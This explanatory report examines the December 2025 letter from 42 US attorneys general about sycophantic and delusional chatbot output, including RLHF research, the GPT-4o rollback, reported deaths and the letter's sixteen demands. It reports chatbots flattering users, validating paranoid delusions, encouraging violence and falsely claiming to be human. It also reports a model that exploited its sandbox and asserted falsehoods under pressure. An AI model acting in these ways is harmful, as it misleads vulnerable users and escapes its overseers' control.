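# The December 2025 letter from 42 US attorneys general on "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs

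## What led to the letter: flattering chatbots, reported deaths and a first warning in 2025

On 9 December 2025 the attorneys general of 38 US states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote to 13 companies that make or distribute AI chatbots, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Character Technologies. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), they warned that sycophancy and "delusional output" may break existing state law. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what wins the user's approval instead of what is true or good for the user. "Delusional output" is the attorneys general's term for any output that is false or likely to mislead, including output in which a chatbot presents itself as human. They asked the companies to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026.

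A letter like this is not legally binding, so its force depends on what the signatories can do next. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a company, serve it with a subpoena (a legally binding demand for documents or testimony) and sue it on the state's behalf. Attorneys general usually rely on state consumer protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It already applies to AI products, so they don't need a new AI statute. Some had begun investigating AI companies before the letter. Ken Paxton of Texas opened investigations of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio on 18 August 2025 over children's privacy and chatbots that passed for mental health services, the marketing news site PPC Land reported. In April 2026, James Uthmeier of Florida opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's part in a mass shooting and subpoenaed OpenAI,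 which denied responsibility, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

Attorneys general often act in groups because the company involved sells the same product in every state. A joint inquiry lets small offices share staff, evidence and costs, and signatures from both parties make it harder for a company to dismiss the matter as political. The nonpartisan National Association of Attorneys General gives them a forum for this work. Each office that signs a joint letter still decides for itself whether to sue.

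### How training can reward flattery

The attorneys general partly blame sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Developers use RLHF after training a base model on a very large body of text and tuning it on examples of good answers.

Suppose a user writes that he stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because he has felt well for a month, and that he thinks he was right to stop. The model drafts two answers. The first explains that the tablets are probably why his readings are good, that his blood pressure can rise again without symptoms, and that he should ring his doctor. The second congratulates him on listening to his body and says nobody knows it better than he does. Of ten raters who compare the drafts, four pick the first and six pick the second, which is warmer, though none of them can check whether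 it is medically sound.

A separate program, the preference model, learns to predict such choices by giving every answer a score. In the usual set-up, the chance that raters prefer answer B to answer A is 1/(1 + e^−(b−a)), where a and b are the two scores, so a 60–40 split in favour of the flattering answer gives it a lead of about 0.4. Developers then adjust the chatbot, over a great many prompts, to make high-scoring answers more likely. If they optimise hard enough for the score, the chatbot will give the flattering answer nearly every time, rather than 60% of the time, unless some other part of the training prevents it. This can happen without anyone wanting a dishonest product.

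Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this effect in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When they challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's rating data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters had chosen. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

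"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested how the preference model used for Claude 2 scored responses to 266 popular misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The attorneys general cite the paper for the claim that RLHF "is known to encourage" agreement over truth, which is a little stronger than what the paper found. Optimising against the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, and the models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

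Those assistants are long out of date. A newer paper, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, at each training stage that could be obtained. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer because a user objected, but every model that had gone through later training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up confident answers as readily as uncertain ones. The later stages include tuning on example answers as well as preference training, so the result points to the whole process that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with RLHF as one part of it.

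It is harder to measure how sycophantic a given product is. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and noted that researchers had not checked whether people perceive the models' answers as sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented commercial example comes from OpenAI itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon found it far too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the developers had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

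The buttons differ from the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied in one way that seems important. A thumbs-up comes from the person the answer flatters, whereas the crowd-workers in the misconception test were choosing between answers to someone else's mistaken belief.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, and it launched the update because the users liked it. It has since called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April staff were changing the model's standing instructions to soften the effect, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

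In the May post, OpenAI conceded that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and that this could raise concerns about mental health. Seven months later, the attorneys general used much of that wording in their own definition of sycophancy. OpenAI also admitted that it had only recently realized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

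### Five reported incidents

The December letter begins its argument with a list of tragedies and harms. The first five items concern particular people, and the later ones are broad categories, such as hospitalisations for psychosis. When the attorneys general wrote, no court had found that a chatbot caused any of these deaths. The accounts below come from relatives, plaintiffs, police and reporters.

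Thongbue Wongbandue, the 76-year-old from New Jersey, had suffered a stroke years earlier and had lately become confused. On Facebook Messenger he began chatting with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona Meta had created. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), drew on a transcript from the family. Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and later gave him a street address in New York with a door code. On 25 March 2025 he hurried out in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Meta declined to comment on the death. A notice at the top of the chat warned that AI generated the messages, and "AI" appeared under the persona's name, next to a blue tick of the kind Meta uses to mark authentic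 profiles.

The attorneys general relied on a local television report for the case of Alexander Taylor, the 35-year-old from Florida. That report, WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter*, consists largely of his father's account. Taylor, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, had grown attached to a chatbot persona he named Juliet. His father said that in mid-April 2025 Taylor received the message "They are killing me, it hurts", along with a call for revenge. On 25 April Taylor punched his father, who called the police, and officers shot Taylor dead when he charged at them with a butcher's knife. The police chief called the shooting justified, but the father blames the police for not sending a crisis team.

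The letter's source is unclear about which product was involved. WPTV quotes the father as referring to "Claude AI", Anthropic's chatbot. Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman*, which summarises reports in Rolling Stone and the New York Times, identifies Juliet as a ChatGPT persona, though Taylor had also experimented with Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Chat logs in that account include the line "You should want blood. You're not wrong." By then, Taylor had stopped taking his psychiatric medication and had learned how to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

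The Connecticut case has the largest public record. On 5 August 2025 police in Greenwich found the bodies of Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, and his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, whom he had killed before killing himself. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT, which he called Bobby, and had posted hours of these conversations online. The letter's source is WABC's *ChatGPT believed to have played role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025), another local television report, which includes the line "Whether this world or the next, I'll find you." The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) goes into more detail, drawing on nearly 23 hours of video and 72 pages of police reports. In those videos ChatGPT agreed that a vodka bottle's new packaging pointed to an attempt on his life, found a demonic symbol in a restaurant receipt, and produced a "clinical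 cognitive profile" that rated his risk of delusion "near zero".

The same reporters found that Soelberg had a history of alcoholism, suicide threats and attempts dating back to 2018, years before ChatGPT existed. They did not have the full chat log. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft for wrongful death two days after the letter, Fortune (2025) reported. In the public chats, Soelberg does not discuss killing Adams or himself, according to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*, and the estate complains that OpenAI will not hand over the rest. The estate also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested a mental health professional, while OpenAI told the Journal that the chatbot had encouraged him to contact outside professionals. The Journal's reporters found one such suggestion, to call the emergency services, which ChatGPT made because he believed someone had poisoned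 him. Soelberg's own estate filed a second suit on 29 December, according to *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, published by its lawyers, Hagens Berman.

Both teenagers' cases come from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer, 14, of Florida, used Character.AI to talk to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. When he confided that he sometimes thought about killing himself, the chatbot replied in character with an angry demand to know why he would do such a thing. His mother's complaint also quotes a last exchange in which he wrote of coming home to the character and the chatbot's reply urged him to. The attorneys general cite a May 2025 court order in her suit, but at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true to decide whether the case may proceed. Character.AI declined to discuss the suit with Reuters and pointed to its notices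 that the personas are not real people.

Adam Raine, 16, of California, used ChatGPT for several hours a day. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had coached him in planning his death. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, they also allege that the company had removed safeguards that would have cut such conversations off, and OpenAI responded that it had added protections for users in distress. For this case, the attorneys general cite an NPR report on bereaved parents.

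### Cause and frequency

Chat logs can be used to establish what a chatbot wrote. If Soelberg's videos are genuine, ChatGPT assured a paranoid man that he was sane, which is a defect whether or not it contributed to the deaths. But the logs can't be used to determine whether he and his mother would otherwise be alive. People who are becoming psychotic may talk to chatbots more because of their illness, in which case long delusional conversations would precede many breakdowns even if they did nothing to cause them. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because they came from families, lawyers and reporters, and nobody compiles a matching list of people whom a chatbot steadied.

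The New Jersey case has the most direct causal link of the five. Wongbandue's fall was an accident, but he is unlikely to have been running for a train that night without the invitation. The case also has the least to do with flattery, since the fatal element was a false claim to be a person. The faulty GPT-4o update does not explain much either. Taylor received his message about Juliet's death before OpenAI released the update, and Soelberg's chats became increasingly delusional in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

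Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, told the Journal that he had treated 12 patients hospitalised in emergencies involving AI use. His middle view, that a chatbot worsens an illness it may not have started, fits the evidence fairly well. "Psychosis thrives when reality stops pushing back," he said, and a chatbot that agrees with everything removes some of that resistance.

The uncertainty is a bigger problem for the families than for the attorneys general. A plaintiff in a wrongful death suit has to show that the product helped cause the death, but under most state consumer protection laws an attorney general can act against a deceptive practice without proving that it injured any particular person.

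There are few figures on how common these problems are, and the main ones come from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". With 900 million users, that is more than 1.35 million people a week, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI put possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.07%, or some 630,000 people on the same base. These figures count users in distress, most of whom may have been distressed before they used the chatbot, and do not measure how often chatbots cause harm. Still, a fault that appeared in only one in a thousand of the suicidal conversations would reach over a thousand people a week. By contrast, the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, had received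 only seven complaints alleging that chatbots caused or amplified delusions, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

### The warning of August 2025

The attorneys general's first joint letter to the industry had a narrower focus, chatbots' romantic or sensual conversations with children. While reporting on Wongbandue, Horwitz obtained an internal Meta policy document of more than 200 pages that told staff it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passage. On 25 August, eleven days after Reuters published the story, 44 attorneys general wrote to the same 13 companies that later received the December letter. The signatories came from 42 states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions*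 (2025).

The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) released the text, which is short and angry. The attorneys general said they were "uniformly revolted" by Meta's policy and told the companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator". They admitted that regulators had moved too slowly on social media and promised not to repeat the mistake: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

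In their earlier letter, the attorneys general asked for very little that a company could be held to. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), a press release from one of the four offices that led the effort, describes a demand for guardrails against sexualising children. But the letter specifies no guardrail, sets no deadline and does not request a reply. The closest it comes to an instruction is "Don't hurt kids", with an appeal to sound judgment. The association noted in its announcement that the letter "does not propose specific enforcement actions".

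The August letter hardly mentions adults or sycophancy. A footnote does mention another part of the Reuters report, that Meta's rules let chatbots produce "verifiably false" content. The attorneys general said this was outside the letter's scope and that many of them would address it later.

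## The letter of 9 December 2025: definitions, legal claims and sixteen demands

In December the attorneys general took up the false output they had set aside in August. Matthew Platkin of New Jersey and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts, both Democrats, led the letter with two Republicans, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and JB McCuskey of West Virginia. The letter, dated 9 December, became public the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*.

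### Signatories and recipients

Twelve of the 50 states did not sign the letter, although William Tong of Connecticut described it as the consensus of "nearly every attorney general" in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). California and Texas, the two most populous states, are missing from the list in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Texas had not signed the first letter, in August, either, though it was running its own investigations. California had signed that letter, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, as had eight other states that did not sign in December. Two of those eight, Tennessee and North Carolina, had helped lead the August letter. California's absence is the most striking, because 11 of the 13 addressees have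 California addresses.

The attorneys general wrote to seven large technology and AI companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Apple and xAI), to the AI search company Perplexity, and to five named makers of companion chatbots: Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI, Luka and Replika. Luka and Replika are the same company, so the letter had 12 distinct recipients. *AI* (2025), the Italian Data Protection Authority's notice of a €5 million fine, describes Luka as the company that manages Replika, and Replika's website lists its job openings as roles at Luka. All the recipients got the same demands, although a companion app such as Replika and an office assistant such as Microsoft's pose different risks.

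### What "sycophantic" and "delusional" mean in the letter

Both definitions are in footnotes near the start of the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published in full. The letter defines a model as sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval". The model may do this by exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators", especially through flattery, or by producing, "in ways that were not intended", the emotional effects that OpenAI had described after its faulty update.

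Almost all of this comes from earlier sources. The definition closely follows Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a July briefing by four former government technologists that quotes the same passage from OpenAI. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy*, the phrase about human approval links to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, written before ChatGPT existed, on why AI could be hard to align with human intentions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes her description of sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy".

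The borrowed wording is odd in two ways. The "evaluators" are the people who rate answers during training, not the users the attorneys general want to protect. OpenAI used "in ways that were not intended" to describe its own accident, so a company that deliberately sells a flattering companion could argue that the definition doesn't cover it, though the opening phrase probably does.

Researchers have not agreed on what sycophancy means either. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count. Most recognised open flattery as sycophancy, but they were divided over softened criticism and a reassuring tone. The paper also reviewed 70 papers, 44 of which dealt with models that give way on a checkable fact. Only 11 dealt with models that openly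 validate a user's emotions, which is much closer to what worries the attorneys general.

The choice of test can even reverse the result. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how readily models affirm people who ask for personal advice. A company could therefore sell a chatbot that passes a sycophancy test but is still the kind the attorneys general had in mind.

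The letter defines a "delusional output" as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and includes "anthropomorphic outputs", which the attorneys general do not define. The definition does not mention the user's beliefs. It covers a wrong date for a battle and, taken literally, a short story. Many readers will assume that a delusional output is one that feeds a delusion, since that word normally means a person's fixed false belief. The chatbot lines quoted in the letter, such as "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'", encourage this reading.

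Journalists disagreed about whether "delusional outputs" include hallucinations, a chatbot's confident factual errors. Windows Central's *Attorneys General demand Microsoft and other AI labs fix "delusional outputs"* presented the letter as a warning that hallucinations may be illegal. AppleInsider's *Attorneys general urge Apple and other tech giants to curb harmful AI* said that delusional responses differ from hallucinations because they reinforce what the user already believes. The letter's text supports Windows Central's reading, though AppleInsider's is probably closer to what the attorneys general were worried about.

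### The legal claims

The attorneys general begin by saying that their states' laws require companies to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and safeguard children's privacy online. They cite no statute or case for any of these four duties. They are "concerned" that the companies are breaking these laws by allowing widespread sycophantic and delusional output, but they do not accuse any one company of a particular violation.

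The first two duties come from product liability law. An attorney general would argue that the company knew its chatbot could reinforce a delusion and failed to warn users, or that a model trained to please users is a defective product. The third duty fits the facts best. When Meta's chatbot persona told a confused man that it was a real person and gave him an address, that was a false statement likely to mislead him, which is close to the usual legal definition of deception. The fourth duty is puzzling, because the letter is about what chatbots tell children and barely covers the data companies collect from them.

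The attorneys general next write that in many states it is a crime to encourage someone to shoot up a factory or use drugs, to coerce someone into suicide, or to corrupt a minor by encouraging a sexual offence. They cite *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), in which the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had urged her boyfriend to kill himself. Crimes of this kind generally require intent or recklessness. Carter knew what she was doing, but a chatbot cannot be prosecuted, so a prosecutor would have to show intent or recklessness on the developer's part. Platkin blurred the distinction between software and developer when he spoke of software that "risks breaking a host of criminal and civil laws", as quoted by Morristown Minute. The letter states more carefully that developers "may be held accountable".

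The attorneys general state that "it is illegal to provide mental health advice without a license". Taken literally, this would cover a friend who suggests a walk. Licensing laws usually restrict practising a profession or claiming its title, so they fit a persona that poses as a therapist better than an assistant that answers an unhappy user kindly. The first statute cited for the claim is from Arizona, whose attorney general did not sign the letter.

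The last laws the letter cites are state laws on online services for children. Maryland bars companies from encouraging children to act against their own best interests and requires assessments of a product's impact. Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code imposes a duty of care towards children, though it was not due to take effect until January 2027. The attorneys general add that chatbots which tell children to keep secrets violate parental rights. The Supreme Court decisions they cite to support this claim protect parents against the government and do not bind private companies.

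The evidence on children is also narrow. The attorneys general list ten kinds of disturbing conversation, including one in which a bot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from the parents, but for eight of the ten they cite a single report on Character.AI by an advocacy group, ParentsTogether Action. That report may be good evidence against Character Technologies, but hardly against Apple or Perplexity.

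The letter also shows signs of haste. The cross-references for the quoted chatbot lines point two footnotes too early, so the one for "I'm REAL" leads to an article from an association of AI researchers. The link to that article includes a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it supplies, which suggests that somebody working on the letter used ChatGPT to find the article.

The law firm Fox Rothschild warned in *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) that companies offering their customers someone else's chatbot could also be liable for its output.

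### The dark-pattern argument

The attorneys general also call sycophantic and delusional outputs dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users against their own interest or impair their free choice. A common example is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. They rely on one piece of research to extend the term to chatbots.

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, assembled 660 prompts intended to provoke six kinds of behaviour and put them to 14 models. Three of those models then judged the answers. On average the models showed the behaviour in question 48% of the time:

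| Behaviour | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% |
| Fostering a false friendship to keep the user | 77% |
| Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 13% |

This gives the attorneys general some support for treating flattery and posing as human as dark patterns. But sycophancy, the main subject of their letter, was the least common of the six categories, even though the prompts were meant to provoke it. The rates don't show how often these patterns occur in ordinary use, and the newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the six categories is plain factual error, so the study does not support calling every "delusional" output a dark pattern.

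The dark-pattern label also conflicts somewhat with the attorneys general's account of RLHF, in which sycophancy grows "in ways unintended by the developer". People usually think of a dark pattern as something a company chose because it was profitable. This matters less in court, since a practice can often be deceptive even if no one meant it to be.

### The sixteen demands

The demands fall into seven groups. The numbers are those in the letter.

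| Kind | What the companies should do |
|---|---|
| Testing and recall | Test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional output before release (2); recall products if they cannot stem dangerous output (3) |
| Warnings and notices | Keep a warning permanently on screen (4); notify users exposed to potentially harmful output (10) |
| Governance | Adopt policies on sycophantic and delusional output and train the people who provide RLHF in them (1); adopt policies against dark patterns (5); separate safety decisions from revenue (6); name responsible executives and tie performance measures to safety (7) |
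| Outside scrutiny | Accept independent audits, share child-safety assessments and allow outside testing before release (8) |
| Public reporting | Publish response timelines, incident logs and complaint statistics (9); report datasets, sources and areas prone to bias, sycophancy or delusion (11); commit to releasing safety results before rollouts (12) |
| Complaints and staff | Provide complaint channels and protect workers who raise concerns (13) |
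| Children | Prevent illegal output that encourages grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents (14); publish a protocol for reporting dangerous conversations (15); fit conversations to the user's age (16) |

The warning in demand 4 must be "permanently viewable on the same screen" where the user types. This is easy to do on a website but impossible on a voice assistant without a screen. The warning may also do little good, since Thongbue Wongbandue's chat with Meta's persona had a notice at the top that AI generated the messages.

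The attorneys general want recall procedures with "provable track records of success", and point to a checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. A chatbot that runs on the company's own servers is easier to withdraw than a physical product, and OpenAI undid its GPT-4o update in about a day. But Meta can't recall copies of its Llama models that people have downloaded to their own machines.

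Demand 8 could change the industry more than any other demand. State and federal regulators could review the audits, and academics and civil society groups could test a model before its release and publish their findings "without prior approval from the company". The attorneys general do not specify who would choose the testers, how long they would have or who would pay.

The 24-hour limit in demand 9 is only an example of what a company might put in its public timeline: "response within 24 hours for high-risk outputs". The letter defines neither "response" nor "high-risk", so an acknowledgement might be enough. The harder part is publishing the specific changes a company makes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluation when it detects sycophantic or delusional output. Companies guard such details from competitors, and some of the details could help people get around safeguards.

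The demands on children are among the most loosely worded. Demand 15 requires a company to publish a protocol on "whether and when" it will alert mental health professionals, the police or parents, so a protocol of never alerting anyone would comply. Demand 16 says young children should not see "the same levels of violent and sexual outputs as fully-grown adults", which a company could satisfy by showing them slightly less. The attorneys general surely want more than this, but the companies' lawyers will follow the literal wording.

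Much of demands 3 and 6 to 13 closely matches a list of proposals by three former federal officials, which Georgetown Law (2025) published five weeks earlier. Both contain the sentence "Separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety." The attorneys general don't cite the list, and either group could have drawn on the other. The overlap helps explain why a letter asking for voluntary action requests "mandatory public reporting", which would make more sense as a proposal to lawmakers. Two of the Georgetown proposals have no counterpart among the 16 demands: to stop making money from minors' data, and to stop paying executives in ways that reward sycophantic design.

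The Georgetown list is only about sycophancy, but the letter also applies the same duties to delusional output. Because that term covers anything false, the duties become much broader.

### Demand 10 and an ordinary mistake

Under demand 10, a company should "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional output. If a chatbot told someone that cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge, the answer would be delusional because it is false, even though it involves no flattery. It would also be potentially harmful, because someone who relied on it could get food poisoning.

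The company first has to discover the mistake. A user who believes the answer has no reason to complain, so the company would have to check the factual claims in stored conversations against something more reliable than the model. It would then have to find everyone else who had received the same advice in different words, and notify them all. It could not reach people who had used the chatbot without an account. If such mistakes reached one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, OpenAI would have to send 900,000 notices a week, and people would soon stop reading them. A company with a checker good enough to find these mistakes could also use it to check answers before users saw them.

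Notices make more sense after a known fault. In April 2025 OpenAI knew which update had gone wrong and when it had been live, and could have sent one message to the people who had used it. The Georgetown paper seems to refer to something like this, since its model was the notice that Flo, a period-tracking app, had to send its users about Flo's sharing of their health data.

There are still good reasons for a broad definition. The attorneys general cite a poisoning among the harms, and AppleInsider describes a 60-year-old who poisoned himself after a chatbot suggested replacing table salt with sodium bromide. Bad advice led to that harm without any flattery. In Wongbandue's case, the central problem was a chatbot's false claim to be human. Consumer protection law is also concerned with whether a statement misleads people, whatever caused it. Under a narrower definition, the parties could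 argue in every case over whether an output was sycophantic or simply wrong, and outsiders could seldom settle that without the company's records.

The letter's breadth also creates a constitutional risk. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reported that First Amendment experts cited *NRA v. Vullo* in an earlier dispute over chatbots' unflattering answers about Donald Trump. The National Rifle Association had sued a New York regulator over letters that pressed insurers to stop serving it, and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce companies in order to suppress speech they dislike. An attorney general who threatens action over any "false" output comes closer to such coercion than one who objects to a chatbot posing as a person or encouraging suicide.

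The broad definition therefore works tolerably well in a warning about deceptive practices, but it is a poor trigger for notices and incident logs. The attorneys general would have lost very little by limiting those duties to known faults and to output that reinforces a delusion, encourages violence or self-harm, or presents the chatbot as human.

### A request backed by a warning

The companies had 38 days, over Christmas and New Year, to confirm their commitment to the safeguards. The attorneys general set no penalty for missing that deadline and no date for putting the safeguards into effect. They asked the companies to email their replies, with possible times for a meeting, to four officials in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. To force a change, an attorney general would still have to win in court or negotiate a settlement.

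The letter could still make a later case easier. A company that had received it could hardly claim that nobody had warned it, and what a company knew about a risk often matters in a suit over failure to warn users. The companies' lawyers also had a reason to promise as little as possible. If a company publicly promised all 16 safeguards and then failed to tell users about a harmful error, an attorney general could sue over the broken promise, which would be a simpler deception case than any described in the letter.

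## How companies answered, and the federal move against state AI laws

In the days after the letter became public, none of the companies that commented promised any of the 16 safeguards. OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns. In a statement quoted in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025), it added that it was training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world support. Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate and called that work "neither simple nor political", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

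OpenAI described work it had begun before the letter and did not mention audits, recalls or keeping safety decisions separate from revenue. Perplexity answered only the part of the complaint about accuracy and did not mention flattery or vulnerable users.

The 16 January 2026 deadline passed with no publicly known commitment from any of the companies. No written reply or account of a meeting appears to be public either, though some companies may have replied privately.

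### Three demands and the companies' own documents

Demand 4 was for a permanent on-screen warning about harmful output. ChatGPT already had a small line near its text box telling users that it can make mistakes, but that line does not mention any risk to their mental health. In October 2025, before the letter, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* described another measure, "gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions". These reminders reach the heavy users who worry the attorneys general most, but they appear only occasionally and are about the length of the session, not what the chatbot may get wrong.

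Demand 12 asked companies to release safety results that cover sycophancy, which Anthropic had already done before the letter. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a safety document that developers usually publish with a new model, included investigations of sycophancy. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that training can also overcorrect for sycophancy.

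OpenAI's nearest equivalent in 2025 was a pair of new tests, for emotional reliance and mental health, that it added to its GPT-5 documents in October. The first checks whether ChatGPT encourages unhealthy attachment, which also worried the attorneys general. However, AI models graded the tests against OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI also published the results after the updated model went live on 3 October, whereas the attorneys general wanted results before a rollout.

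Publishing early has a drawback, because first versions need correcting. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In its safety overview of the same model, OpenAI reported that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. That is a step towards demand 16, though parents can't tell from "more consistently" how often the limits fail.

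Anthropic reported that an external testing partner had seen Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but still disclosed it. It also conceded that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false, which is very close to what the attorneys general call delusional output. Anthropic published the partner's finding itself, whereas demand 8 would let testers publish their own findings.

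OpenAI's reminders and tests predate the letter, and Anthropic's later sycophancy results continued an existing practice, so both are poor evidence that the letter changed anything.

### The case for one national rule

Several of the companies that received the letter were also asking the federal government to limit the states' role in regulating AI. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had called for national standards instead of separate rules in each state, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Part of their argument is that a start-up offering a chatbot nationwide has to find out what every state requires, and that this legal work takes up a far larger share of a ten-person company's budget than of Google's. The other part is that state laws could overwhelm a young industry and help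 its Chinese competitors, a warning that Bloomberg's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) attributes to executives including Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

*Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had passed over 100. The larger number is not very informative, since a bill imposes no duties unless it passes. Some of the laws that did pass are narrow and would affect few chatbot start-ups, such as bans on making sexual images of people without their consent or limits on how insurers use AI to decide claims. The cost argument is still reasonable, although the largest companies led the lobbying. It is weaker against the December letter, because the 42 attorneys general all made the same 16 requests.

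President Donald Trump had asked Congress to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In response, 36 attorneys general urged congressional leaders on 25 November 2025 not to block such laws, two weeks before the letter to the companies. They came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's list. The December letter's main phrase was already in use. Morristown Minute's *36 AGs Warn Congress Against Ban on State AI Protections* quotes the attorneys general as "deeply troubled by sycophantic and delusional generative AI outputs".

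Their strongest point was that Congress had no national standard ready, so a ban would have replaced state rules with nothing. They said this "risks disastrous consequences for our communities". They also pointed out that existing laws against unfair and deceptive practices apply to AI tools, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025).

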